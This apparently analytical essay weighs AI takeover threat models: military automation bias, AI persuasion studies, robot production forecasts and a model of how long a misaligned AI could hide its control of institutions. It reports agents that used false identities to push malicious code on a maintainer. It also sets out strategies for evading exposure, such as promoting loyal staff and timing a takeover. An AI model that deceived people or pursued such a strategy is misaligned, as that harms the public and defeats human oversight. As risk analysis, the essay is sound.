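Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

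Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. This probably understates how much they deferred, because someone who already agreed with the advice had no reason to change. If about half the advice was wrong, it would have contradicted about half of their first answers, however good they were at the task. They may therefore have changed their answers nearly half the time when the advice contradicted them.

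When the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, people changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI, but when the adviser was described as still in training, they did so more often for the AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least familiarity with AI changed their answers after AI advice 19% of the time, compared with a peak of 29% for people with moderate familiarity and 22% for those with the most.

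These participants were ordinary adults looking at pictures, with no commander and no real aircraft to shoot down. To get closer to the military, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its reliability more closely.

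The researchers think military education may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets they contacted took part. Members of the public had answered the survey by mid-2023, two years before the cadets, when many people had barely used a chatbot, so the timing may account for some of the difference. Cadets are also students who have not yet had to make such decisions in a war.

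*Black Box Warfare*, a study whose abstract the security expert Bruce Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), comes closer to real combat. The researchers built a replica of an AI system that armed forces use to choose targets, and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The aversion weakened when the system explained its recommendations.

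These participants knew far more about the military than Horowitz and Kahn's did, and they were still reluctant to trust an algorithm when innocent people might die. That supports the view that human participation is a check. But a misaligned AI could write the explanations as well as the recommendations, so it might benefit from the features that made these soldiers more trusting.

One reader of Schneier's post contrasted the results with reports from Gaza that operators had approved some targets suggested by Lavender, an Israeli AI system, in as little as 20 seconds. Perhaps soldiers are more careful when they know researchers are watching. But Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept.

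*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of a more senior group of officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about AI systems for strategic decisions. Lushenko varied several features of the hypothetical systems at once and found that the officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. Nobody observed the officers making decisions, and those who say they would want good oversight might still do without it in a crisis.

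Accidents give some evidence of how soldiers respond to automated systems outside surveys. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of relying on the automated settings. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's output and shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

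In the Patriot accidents, soldiers used lethal force because of a machine's error, but they were following their own army's procedures for dealing with an apparent enemy. An order to act against their own government would seem much stranger, and the accidents don't show how soldiers would respond to one.

A good record might make an AI's errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues discuss earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. A misaligned AI that had given excellent advice for years might therefore face the least scrutiny when it began to mislead people.

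The aircraft experiments also didn't test what may be the easiest way to influence a commander, which is to remove options before he sees them. Participants could look at each aircraft and form an opinion before they received any advice. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI-assisted work can narrow a commander's options long before he realises that anyone has made a choice. A commander with ordinary automation bias can still see the alternatives, but if software has already removed them, even one well trained at West Point may have no reason to be suspicious.

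A more direct test would be to send military units a mix of human and AI-written orders during an exercise, some routine and some alarming, and record which ones they checked. An army might well keep the results secret, since they would show its enemies how easily it could be deceived.

### Winning arguments

An AI that works through a human proxy has to influence that person before anyone else will obey. The best recent evidence on how persuasive AI systems are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

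In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinion, in percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI shifted it.

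| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's opponents were strong debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

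The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, compared with 12 when they slowed it down. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

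The fourth experiment tested whether people would give away money. Eighteen canvassers, from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children, competed with an AI to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions later faded. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They also couldn't detect any effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment.

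Persuading someone to give 21 pence is much easier than persuading a general to join a plot. The general could lose his career, freedom or life, and he would have time to consult other people. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their donations were low-stakes. They also note that participants had chosen to take part and were talking to strangers, so the AI might do less well against friends or colleagues they already trusted.

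Gaining command over people is different from persuading them. An officer will often obey a superior he disagrees with, and an AI that wins an argument doesn't gain the superior's right to decide. But an AI working through a president would need to persuade only a few people, so its effect on them matters more than its average effect on thousands of volunteers.

Some evidence suggests that an AI can win over people who initially disagree with it. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans. A politician with strong reasons to resist might be harder to persuade than someone with a mild opinion about British policy. But an AI adviser could talk to him every day for years, which might make up for the fading of the persuasive effect. Hackenburg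 and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

The AI's speed might also give it less of an advantage in government than in the experiment. The researchers stopped participants from pasting in text, so human persuaders could not use prepared answers. In government, a minister's staff could give him a thick briefing, and a rival could use a second AI to write one. Whether the second AI's briefing protected the minister would depend on whether that AI shared the first one's aims.

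### What AI agents have tried

In July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, AI agents tried to deceive real people without being instructed to. The institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used false identities to press the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The institute investigated and found no resulting harm in the real world.

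This is evidence that an AI system may try to get people to help it by hiding who is asking, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would comply. Maintainers often have to turn down changes that strangers suggest, so this one was in a good position to refuse, whereas a private expects to carry out orders from his own headquarters. AISI also warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

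The agent's goal was limited to completing the test, and the institute had made misbehaviour easier by allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, mistaken instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the permitted task. The institute isn't certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how often other agents would behave this way outside a test.

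The incident also gives a little evidence about the risk of exposure. The activity began on 25 July, and the institute stopped it on 28 July, within about an hour of discovering it. An AI that needed to keep a secret for years would have failed on the fourth day. But the institute's staff first noticed unusual data transfers, not the deception, and they could review detailed records of what the agents had done. An AI adviser that only wrote misleading memos might not be detected that way.

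One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. This modestly supports Karnofsky's assumption that AIs might cooperate, but these agents all had the same task, while the AIs of rival companies might have to overcome different goals.

### Military staff work

An AI can shape military orders only if armed forces use it to prepare them. In late 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives American military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. By July 2026, it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In September, it had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

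That is up to two-thirds of the department's roughly three million personnel. It is also more than the 1.7 million people the department counted at the end of August as having ever used the platform. Either use grew very quickly or the August figure was out of date.

Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to its AI platform, GenAI.mil, on 31 August after months of security testing. The department intends it for planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. This version is for unclassified work, but the Pentagon's chief AI officer wants to bring GenAI.mil to higher classification levels.

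Officials have also used the platform to produce reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Such reports help legislators learn what the armed forces are doing. If officials signed them without reading them carefully, an AI could influence what the legislators overseeing the military know about it.

User counts don't show how much AI influences decisions, since someone who once used it to tidy up an email presumably counts as a user. The Marine Corps' AI lead said some Marines "jump in and use it" while others are very hesitant, according to MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*. An adviser at the software company Workday said the Pentagon had focused its use of AI on paperwork and mostly kept AI agents away from operational decisions.

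That is reassuring about a sudden coup, but less so about a slow takeover through promotions and budgets, which are also paperwork. Whether an AI could influence these without being noticed would depend on how carefully people read what they signed, which counts of users don't measure.

AI is already closer to combat in a separate American system, Maven, which helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that American forces used it extensively in the war against Iran, where it gave senior commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days to reach them. Earlier, 20 people in an army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Israel and Ukraine also use AI to support decisions in combat.

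Officially, people still decide when to use force. The United States has policies that require human oversight, and OpenAI says its military version of ChatGPT comes with "meaningful human judgment" for high-stakes decisions. But the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options.

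A commander would need time and staff to check such software's output independently, but armed forces are adopting these systems partly to save both.

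## How many people and years a machine economy still needs

Armed forces may come to depend on AI within a few years, but AI will probably depend on people for longer. Forecasters differ by decades about how much longer. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems might become self-sufficient within five years, and more likely than not would within ten. In a debate with Cotra for the magazine Asterisk, Lee said twenty years was the earliest that sounded plausible to him. He put the chance of self-sufficiency by then below 10%, gave a median of fifty years, and thought there was a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

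Lee's doubts are mostly about the physical world. By Cotra's account, he had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. But he has seen promising machines spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he watched small robots deliver lunch at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but they still aren't everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major breakthrough. He expects humanoid robots to take ten to twenty years to go from a prototype with all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines.

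Cotra expects very capable AI to speed this up. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that AI systems will take over AI research first, perhaps within about five years, and that the systems they develop will learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems. After that, self-sufficiency would mainly require building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The delivery robots give some reason to doubt that last estimate, but the comparison is imperfect because delivering lunches is much less profitable than making AI chips.

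### Hands, repairs and the last 1%

Lee thinks the human hand will be especially hard to copy because it has so many touch sensors and moves so precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers can't train robots on what a hand feels because they don't yet have sensors that could record it. Others reply that robots could combine different kinds of sensor, as self-driving cars use radar and lidar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

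Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does. In support of her view, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for handling objects used only about 1% of the computing power that went into leading AI models in other fields. These models seem to lack data. Companies could collect more by putting more robots to work, but if Brooks is right, the data would leave out much of what a hand feels.

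Robot hands are also improving. AgiLink, a spin-off of the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, advertises a hand with touch sensors over its whole surface and has made more than 15,000 hands, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. These are a manufacturer's claims, and they don't show that the hands can do a technician's job. But Lee agrees that robots might not need very good hands. If they were cheap and reliable, people could redesign other machines to suit them, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

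Reliability may be the harder problem. Lee notes that a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not be worth buying. AgiBot told Global Times, in *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), that building a prototype and maintaining robots over the long term are entirely separate challenges. Poor reliability would be more than an expense for a self-sufficient AI, because other robots would have to make and fit the spare parts.

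The unwritten knowledge in chip plants is another obstacle. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because automating those jobs is profitable. A sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by reading the textbooks and learning from its mistakes. Learning this way could be slow, though, since a batch of advanced chips takes months to make.

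Lee isn't sure that automating the jobs would be so profitable. He expects that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to deal with breakdowns, so replacing those workers would save on wages without making a plant run much faster. Cotra thinks the profit would come from building more plants, because AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can easily supply. She seems right about the incentive to automate, at least for chips. Collier pointed out that it might be weaker for the thousands of suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of the suppliers' work.

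Even after robots can do most of a job, someone may have to do the rest. Lee says it is often cheaper to bolt a specialised robot to the floor and have a person bring it parts than to buy a humanoid that can fetch them itself. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs this way and keep hiring people for the remainder. It is also hard to predict how long automating the remainder will take. Ten years ago, the self-driving car company Waymo had software that handled 99% of situations correctly, but it proved very hard to forecast when it would reach 99.99%.

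The remaining work is also spread around the world. If an AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the robots get stuck. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 million people keep today's AI systems running and that robots take over 99% of their work. That leaves enough work for 200,000 people. But if the work is spread over 100,000 sites, and each site needs somebody there day and night, the AI will need about five people per site to cover the shifts, or 500,000 in all, even though most of them would have little to do.

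Robots can spread quickly among similar workplaces. AgiBot took about four months to get its first factory workstation running but one or two weeks for each later copy, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). That speedup helps more in factories, where the same station can appear hundreds of times, than in mines, on telephone poles or in the crawl spaces under buildings, which are the sort of places Lee has in mind.

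### How many people an AI would need

Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which an AI population depends on people but not on experts. The people would wear cameras and earpieces so the AI could see what they were doing and tell them what to do next. Kokotajlo describes the same arrangement, with AI coaching unskilled workers by phone. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. In principle, an AI model could then make all the high-level decisions for a whole society.

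Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people it would take. Cotra first suggested a thousand, imagining millions of robots doing most of the physical work and people doing the rest. Lee said it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, and didn't think thousands could ever be enough. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI population, and Lee agreed. Neither had counted, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. Coefficient Giving also wants researchers to study this supply chain.

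The number of people an AI needs connects the two thresholds, because the fewer it needs, the fewer it has to deceive, pay or coerce. An AI that needs 20 million people, many of them specialists in different countries, could hardly recruit them one by one. It would need the companies that employ them and the governments that keep order around them, so it would have to get a great many institutions to obey it or keep its role secret from them. An AI that needs 10,000 people might get by with one large firm, such as Karnofsky's protected headquarters. Cotra thinks that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern.

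If each worker cost $40,000 a year, 20 million would cost about $800 billion a year, while 10,000 would cost about $400 million, which many companies could afford. If the AI wanted only people who would knowingly work for it, it would have to find about one in every 400 people alive to get 20 million, but only one in 800,000 to get 10,000.

The workers' skills matter as well as their number. If the 10,000 were chip engineers whom nobody could replace, a few hundred of them could bring the AI down by refusing to work, but if they were people following instructions through an earpiece, the AI could replace anyone who refused. So AI that can direct unskilled workers makes refusing less effective, even before robots have replaced anybody. The count covers only the people an AI needs to keep itself running. The AI would also need some way to stop billions of others from attacking it.

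Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with an AI running their society through earpieces, and they might refuse if they saw it that way. But a miner with an earpiece may think he works for a mining company that has bought useful software, and drivers already follow directions from an app all day.

### How fast robot production is growing

Both debaters said they would watch robot production over the next few years. Cotra wants to see graphs of how fast robotic hands improve and how many humanoid robots companies make. Lee would also look at cost and ease of repair, and he said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

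The Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each type companies made in 2025 and how quickly production was doubling.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
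| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would double twelve times between 2025 and 2031 and reach about 66 million a year. Denain and Rivière get about 75 million, presumably because their unrounded trend is slightly faster. If each doubling took nine months, production would double only eight times and reach about 4 million a year.

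Nobody can measure the doubling time precisely enough to choose between these figures, because the trend began with so few robots. Going from a few hundred to a few thousand takes only a handful of customers. Even the total for 2025 is uncertain. The research firm Omdia counted 13,000 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend*, 2026), while its competitor IDC counted about 18,000, six times as many as the year before (CGTN, 2026).

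Growth already seems to be slowing. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) forecasts more than 50,000 shipments for 2026, about 3.1 times the 2025 figure, which implies a doubling time of a little over seven months. If that pace continued, production would reach about 14 million in 2031, nearly four-fifths less than the 66 million that a six-month doubling time would give. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts much slower growth, with about 510,000 shipments in 2030, compared with about 16 million on the six-month trend.

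Most buyers also don't want humanoids for the work a self-sufficient AI would need. Counterpoint Research estimates that in the first half of 2026, more than 60% of humanoids went to entertainment, research or collecting training data, and only 13% to manufacturing. Over 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth, while factories and warehouses were still testing whether humanoids were useful, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Theme parks will buy only a limited number of robots. Demand could grow much faster if humanoids became good at factory work, but we can't predict from the present trend when that will happen.

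So Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts would be high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million if suppliers expanded aggressively.

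Whether 10 million robots a year is a lot depends on how many an AI needs. Cotra speaks of millions of bodies, which would take a year or so to build at that rate. Lee speaks of 100 million or more, which would take at least ten years even if none broke. Lee's worry about repairs also looks serious. A million robots that each needed one new planetary reducer a week would use 52 million reducers a year, and the world now makes about 3 million.

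Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion, and mostly leave out robots that build other robots. They estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff. This estimate is far below Cotra's tens of millions because it excludes the mines, power stations and suppliers. Their production figures could be much too low if very capable AI took over the planning or robots took over the building.

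### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. It divides the process into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

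In the first stage, AI directs human workers, so it doesn't need better robots. Workers carry phones or other sensors, and AI watches what they do, gives them advice and plans the work of whole factories. Forethought guesses that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would also double as office workers lost their jobs to AI. Multiplied together, these gains would raise physical output to about twelve times today's level, which Forethought rounds to ten. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this could happen within a few years.

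Ten seems too high. Firms differ in productivity partly because some have better workers, so multiplying the first two figures probably counts some of the gain twice. A reader of the note also doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide and many office workers would rather live on benefits than do manual work. Another reader thought the estimate might be too low, because the best workers could be many times better than average.

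Whatever the multiplier, this stage closely resembles the world of cameras and earpieces that Lee hoped people would reject, except that people enter it by taking jobs. The economy would use more manual workers than it does now, so AI would depend on at least as many people as before, but much less on what they knew. Millions of people might have been following an AI's directions at work for years before anyone asked whether it should be giving the orders.

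In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and Forethought estimates how quickly the number of robots could double. One method starts with American manufacturing, which each year produces about half the value of its physical capital. If all that output went into new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

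The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and did twice as much an hour might do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would earn back a cost of $100,000 in five months. Building new factories that fast would be extremely expensive, which raises the estimate to one or two years, but cheap AI labour lowers it again to about one. These calculations assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies, so they can't show when the second stage would start.

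Forethought gives inconsistent doubling times, about a year in some places and "a few years" in another. Starting from a million capable robots, reaching 100 million would take less than seven years if the number doubled every year, but about twenty if it doubled every three years. That difference alone would account for much of the gap between Cotra and Lee. Forethought also expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

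Several readers of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that it considers only labour. One cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If robots did 90% of the work of building a factory ten times faster, and the other 10% took as long as before, the factory would go up only about five times faster. Land, energy and raw materials would also become more expensive as robots competed for them. Forethought replies in a note that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have found substitutes or better ways to mine. But past economies didn't double every year, and finding a substitute or opening a mine takes time.

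Energy could also limit how fast a machine economy grows. A factory that ran on solar panels would have to collect enough energy to make the panels for the next factory, which might take around a year with today's panels. Another reader replied that this limit reflects current technology, since some plants double in days using sunlight. Expanding quickly also costs more than expanding slowly. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes such costs for both computing equipment and other capital, while Forethought's one-year figure allows for them only roughly.

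The third stage is nanotechnology, which Forethought thinks could eventually double the amount of physical labour in days or weeks. It bases this on fruit flies, which can double in number in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. Some readers thought a superintelligent AI would go straight to this stage because tiny machines would be faster to develop than clumsy humanoids. Cotra also treats nanotechnology as a separate route to self-sufficiency and finds it hard to give that route a very low probability. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find a route like this, but thinks it could take decades.

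## Which threshold matters more for risk estimates

Which threshold matters more depends on the outcome someone wants to estimate. Whether machines take ten years or fifty to become self-sufficient makes a big difference to the risk of human extinction, but it may matter much less for the risk that people lose control over their future.

### Extinction and disempowerment

An AI that wants to survive needs machines before it can kill everyone, so forecasters should assign little probability to deliberate extinction before the self-sufficiency threshold. They should still assign some, because an AI might not care about surviving or might misjudge what it needs. Levin argues that when today's AI systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona, and he expects a significant fraction of misaligned future systems to behave similarly. Such an AI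 might try to kill everyone at great risk to itself.

An AI may need to reach only the institutional threshold to disempower people, since they could lose control while human workers still ran every power station. But an AI that needs those workers has to keep control until it can do without them, so the risk also depends on how long it takes to reach the self-sufficiency threshold.

Some people doubt that an AI would leave its subjects alive. In the comments on Redwood Research's post about deaths from AI takeover, one reader argued that coup leaders avoid mass killing because they want people to rule over, whereas an AI would not. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live on mineral wealth need very few citizens, and that he still thinks coups are surprisingly bloodless. Another reader answered that such rulers fear sanctions, while an AI wouldn't have to trade with anyone.

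That last claim holds only once an AI has its machines, because if it killed many people before then, it would lose workers and allies. Greenblatt adds that an AI can build up power slowly, and that mass killing along the way would mainly provoke a stronger response. The two camps seem to be describing AIs on opposite sides of the self-sufficiency threshold.

Many published estimates don't separate these outcomes. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Suppose two of them said 5%, one with AI killing everyone in mind and the other with AI ruling everyone in mind. If they learned that useful robots were thirty years further away than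 they had thought, the first should greatly lower her estimate for the next few decades, but the second might hardly change hers.

Individual estimates are also hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of "doom" ranging from less than 0.01% to 99.9%, and notes that the word can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Estimating each outcome separately can give very different results. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked at past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, such as the spread of humans among other species and the invention of other threatening technologies. Averaging them in different ways gave a chance of extinction by 2070 of roughly 0.03% to 4%, but the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control averaged 16% to 26%. He thinks the risk of existential catastrophe, including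 permanent disempowerment, should fall between these two ranges. The comparison is rough, and an expected share of resources is not the same as a chance of takeover, but it suggests that an estimate of extinction alone could miss most of the risk.

### A simple model of the gap

Suppose an AI secretly gains control of institutions and then needs T months to reach self-sufficiency. Let r be its exposure risk, the monthly chance that discovery ends its control. If r is constant and the months are independent, the AI's chance of keeping control is 1 − r for any one month and (1 − r)^T for all T months.

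| Exposure risk per month | One-year gap | Five-year gap | Ten-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 89% | 55% | 30% |

These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured r. At 5% a month, the AI would have an even chance of lasting a little over a year, and at 1%, almost six years.

The risk of a lasting takeover by this route is the chance that the AI captures the institutions multiplied by the chance that its takeover then lasts. If capture were 10% likely and the gap were ten years, the risk would be about 0.02% at the higher exposure risk and 3% at the lower one.

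Faster robotics makes the same capture more dangerous. If the gap shrank from ten years to two, the AI's chance of lasting would rise from 0.2% to 29% at an exposure risk of 5%, and from 30% to 79% at 1%. The proportional increase is far larger at 5% because, where people are good at discovering an AI's role, it fails mainly by needing too much time, so saving time helps it a great deal. Robot production therefore matters even to someone who worries only about captured institutions and not about robots fighting people.

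The length of the gap depends on when the AI gains control as well as on when machines become self-sufficient. If it captured institutions in 2032, the gap would be about four years on Cotra's forecast and 44 on Lee's. With a 1% risk of exposure a month, its chance of getting through the gap unexposed would be about 62% on her forecast and 0.5% on his. But if it captured them in 2070, the gap would be only about six years even on Lee's forecast. An AI that could choose when to take control would do best to wait until companies had nearly finished automating its supply chain for their own reasons.

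An AI could also try to shorten the gap by having captured institutions build machines faster, but this might attract attention. When the monthly exposure risk r is small, the AI's chance of lasting through a gap of T months depends mostly on r multiplied by T, so a 2% monthly risk for 50 months is about as dangerous to it as a 1% monthly risk for 100 months. Halving the gap therefore helps the AI only if the monthly risk less than doubles.

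### Discovery without removal

The exposure risk is the chance that people discover the AI's role multiplied by the chance that its control then collapses. Suppose people have a 5% chance of discovering its role each month, but only one discovery in five ends its control. The exposure risk is then 1% a month, and the AI has a 30% chance of keeping control for ten years. If every discovery ended its control, that chance would be 0.2%.

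Even this assumes that people get a new chance to remove the AI each time they discover it, and they might get only one. If an AI that survived its first exposure could rule openly from then on, its chance of lasting would never fall below 80% in this example, even if the machine base took a century. A long wait for the machine base therefore protects people only if they can remove the AI when they discover it.

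In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) gives several reasons why "correction" might not work. He uses the term for cases where people notice an AI seeking power and stop it. People may correct the AI's behaviour without correcting its goal. If developers punish an AI for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would notice, so incidents might become rarer and make the problem look solved.

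Some companies and governments might also keep using a system they knew was dangerous, for profit or power, or because they thought the risk was small. This would pressure more cautious ones to do the same. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which was still getting worse when he wrote, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about the problem in the 1980s. He acknowledges that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause.

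Removing an AI could also do too much damage. It might have copied itself so widely that people could get rid of it only by shutting down the internet, or it might control weapons that would make a fight extremely destructive. People might then agree to share power with it. Carlsmith doubts this arrangement would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would have reason to keep increasing its share.

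On the other side, he notes that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in nuclear power in some countries, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. A frightening enough incident might bring worldwide bans that now seem out of the question. Governments have already shown some willingness to act. In June 2026, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert the institute surveyed gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

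Restricting a product is much easier than removing a system that ministries rely on every day. Carlsmith also mostly describes AIs that face working governments. If an AI had captured the bodies that would order a ban, discovery might lead to removal less often than his examples suggest. But news that an AI had been secretly running the government would probably alarm people more than a theft or an accident.

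### When the exposure risk changes

A constant exposure risk is a simplification, because an AI's position would probably change over the years. It might entrench itself by promoting people who owed it their careers and moving anyone suspicious of it to other jobs. Suppose its exposure risk starts at 5% a month and halves every year. Its chance of remaining unexposed would be 54% after one year, 31% after five and 30% after ten. A longer gap would then add almost nothing to people's safety after the first few years, so they would need to discover the AI early.

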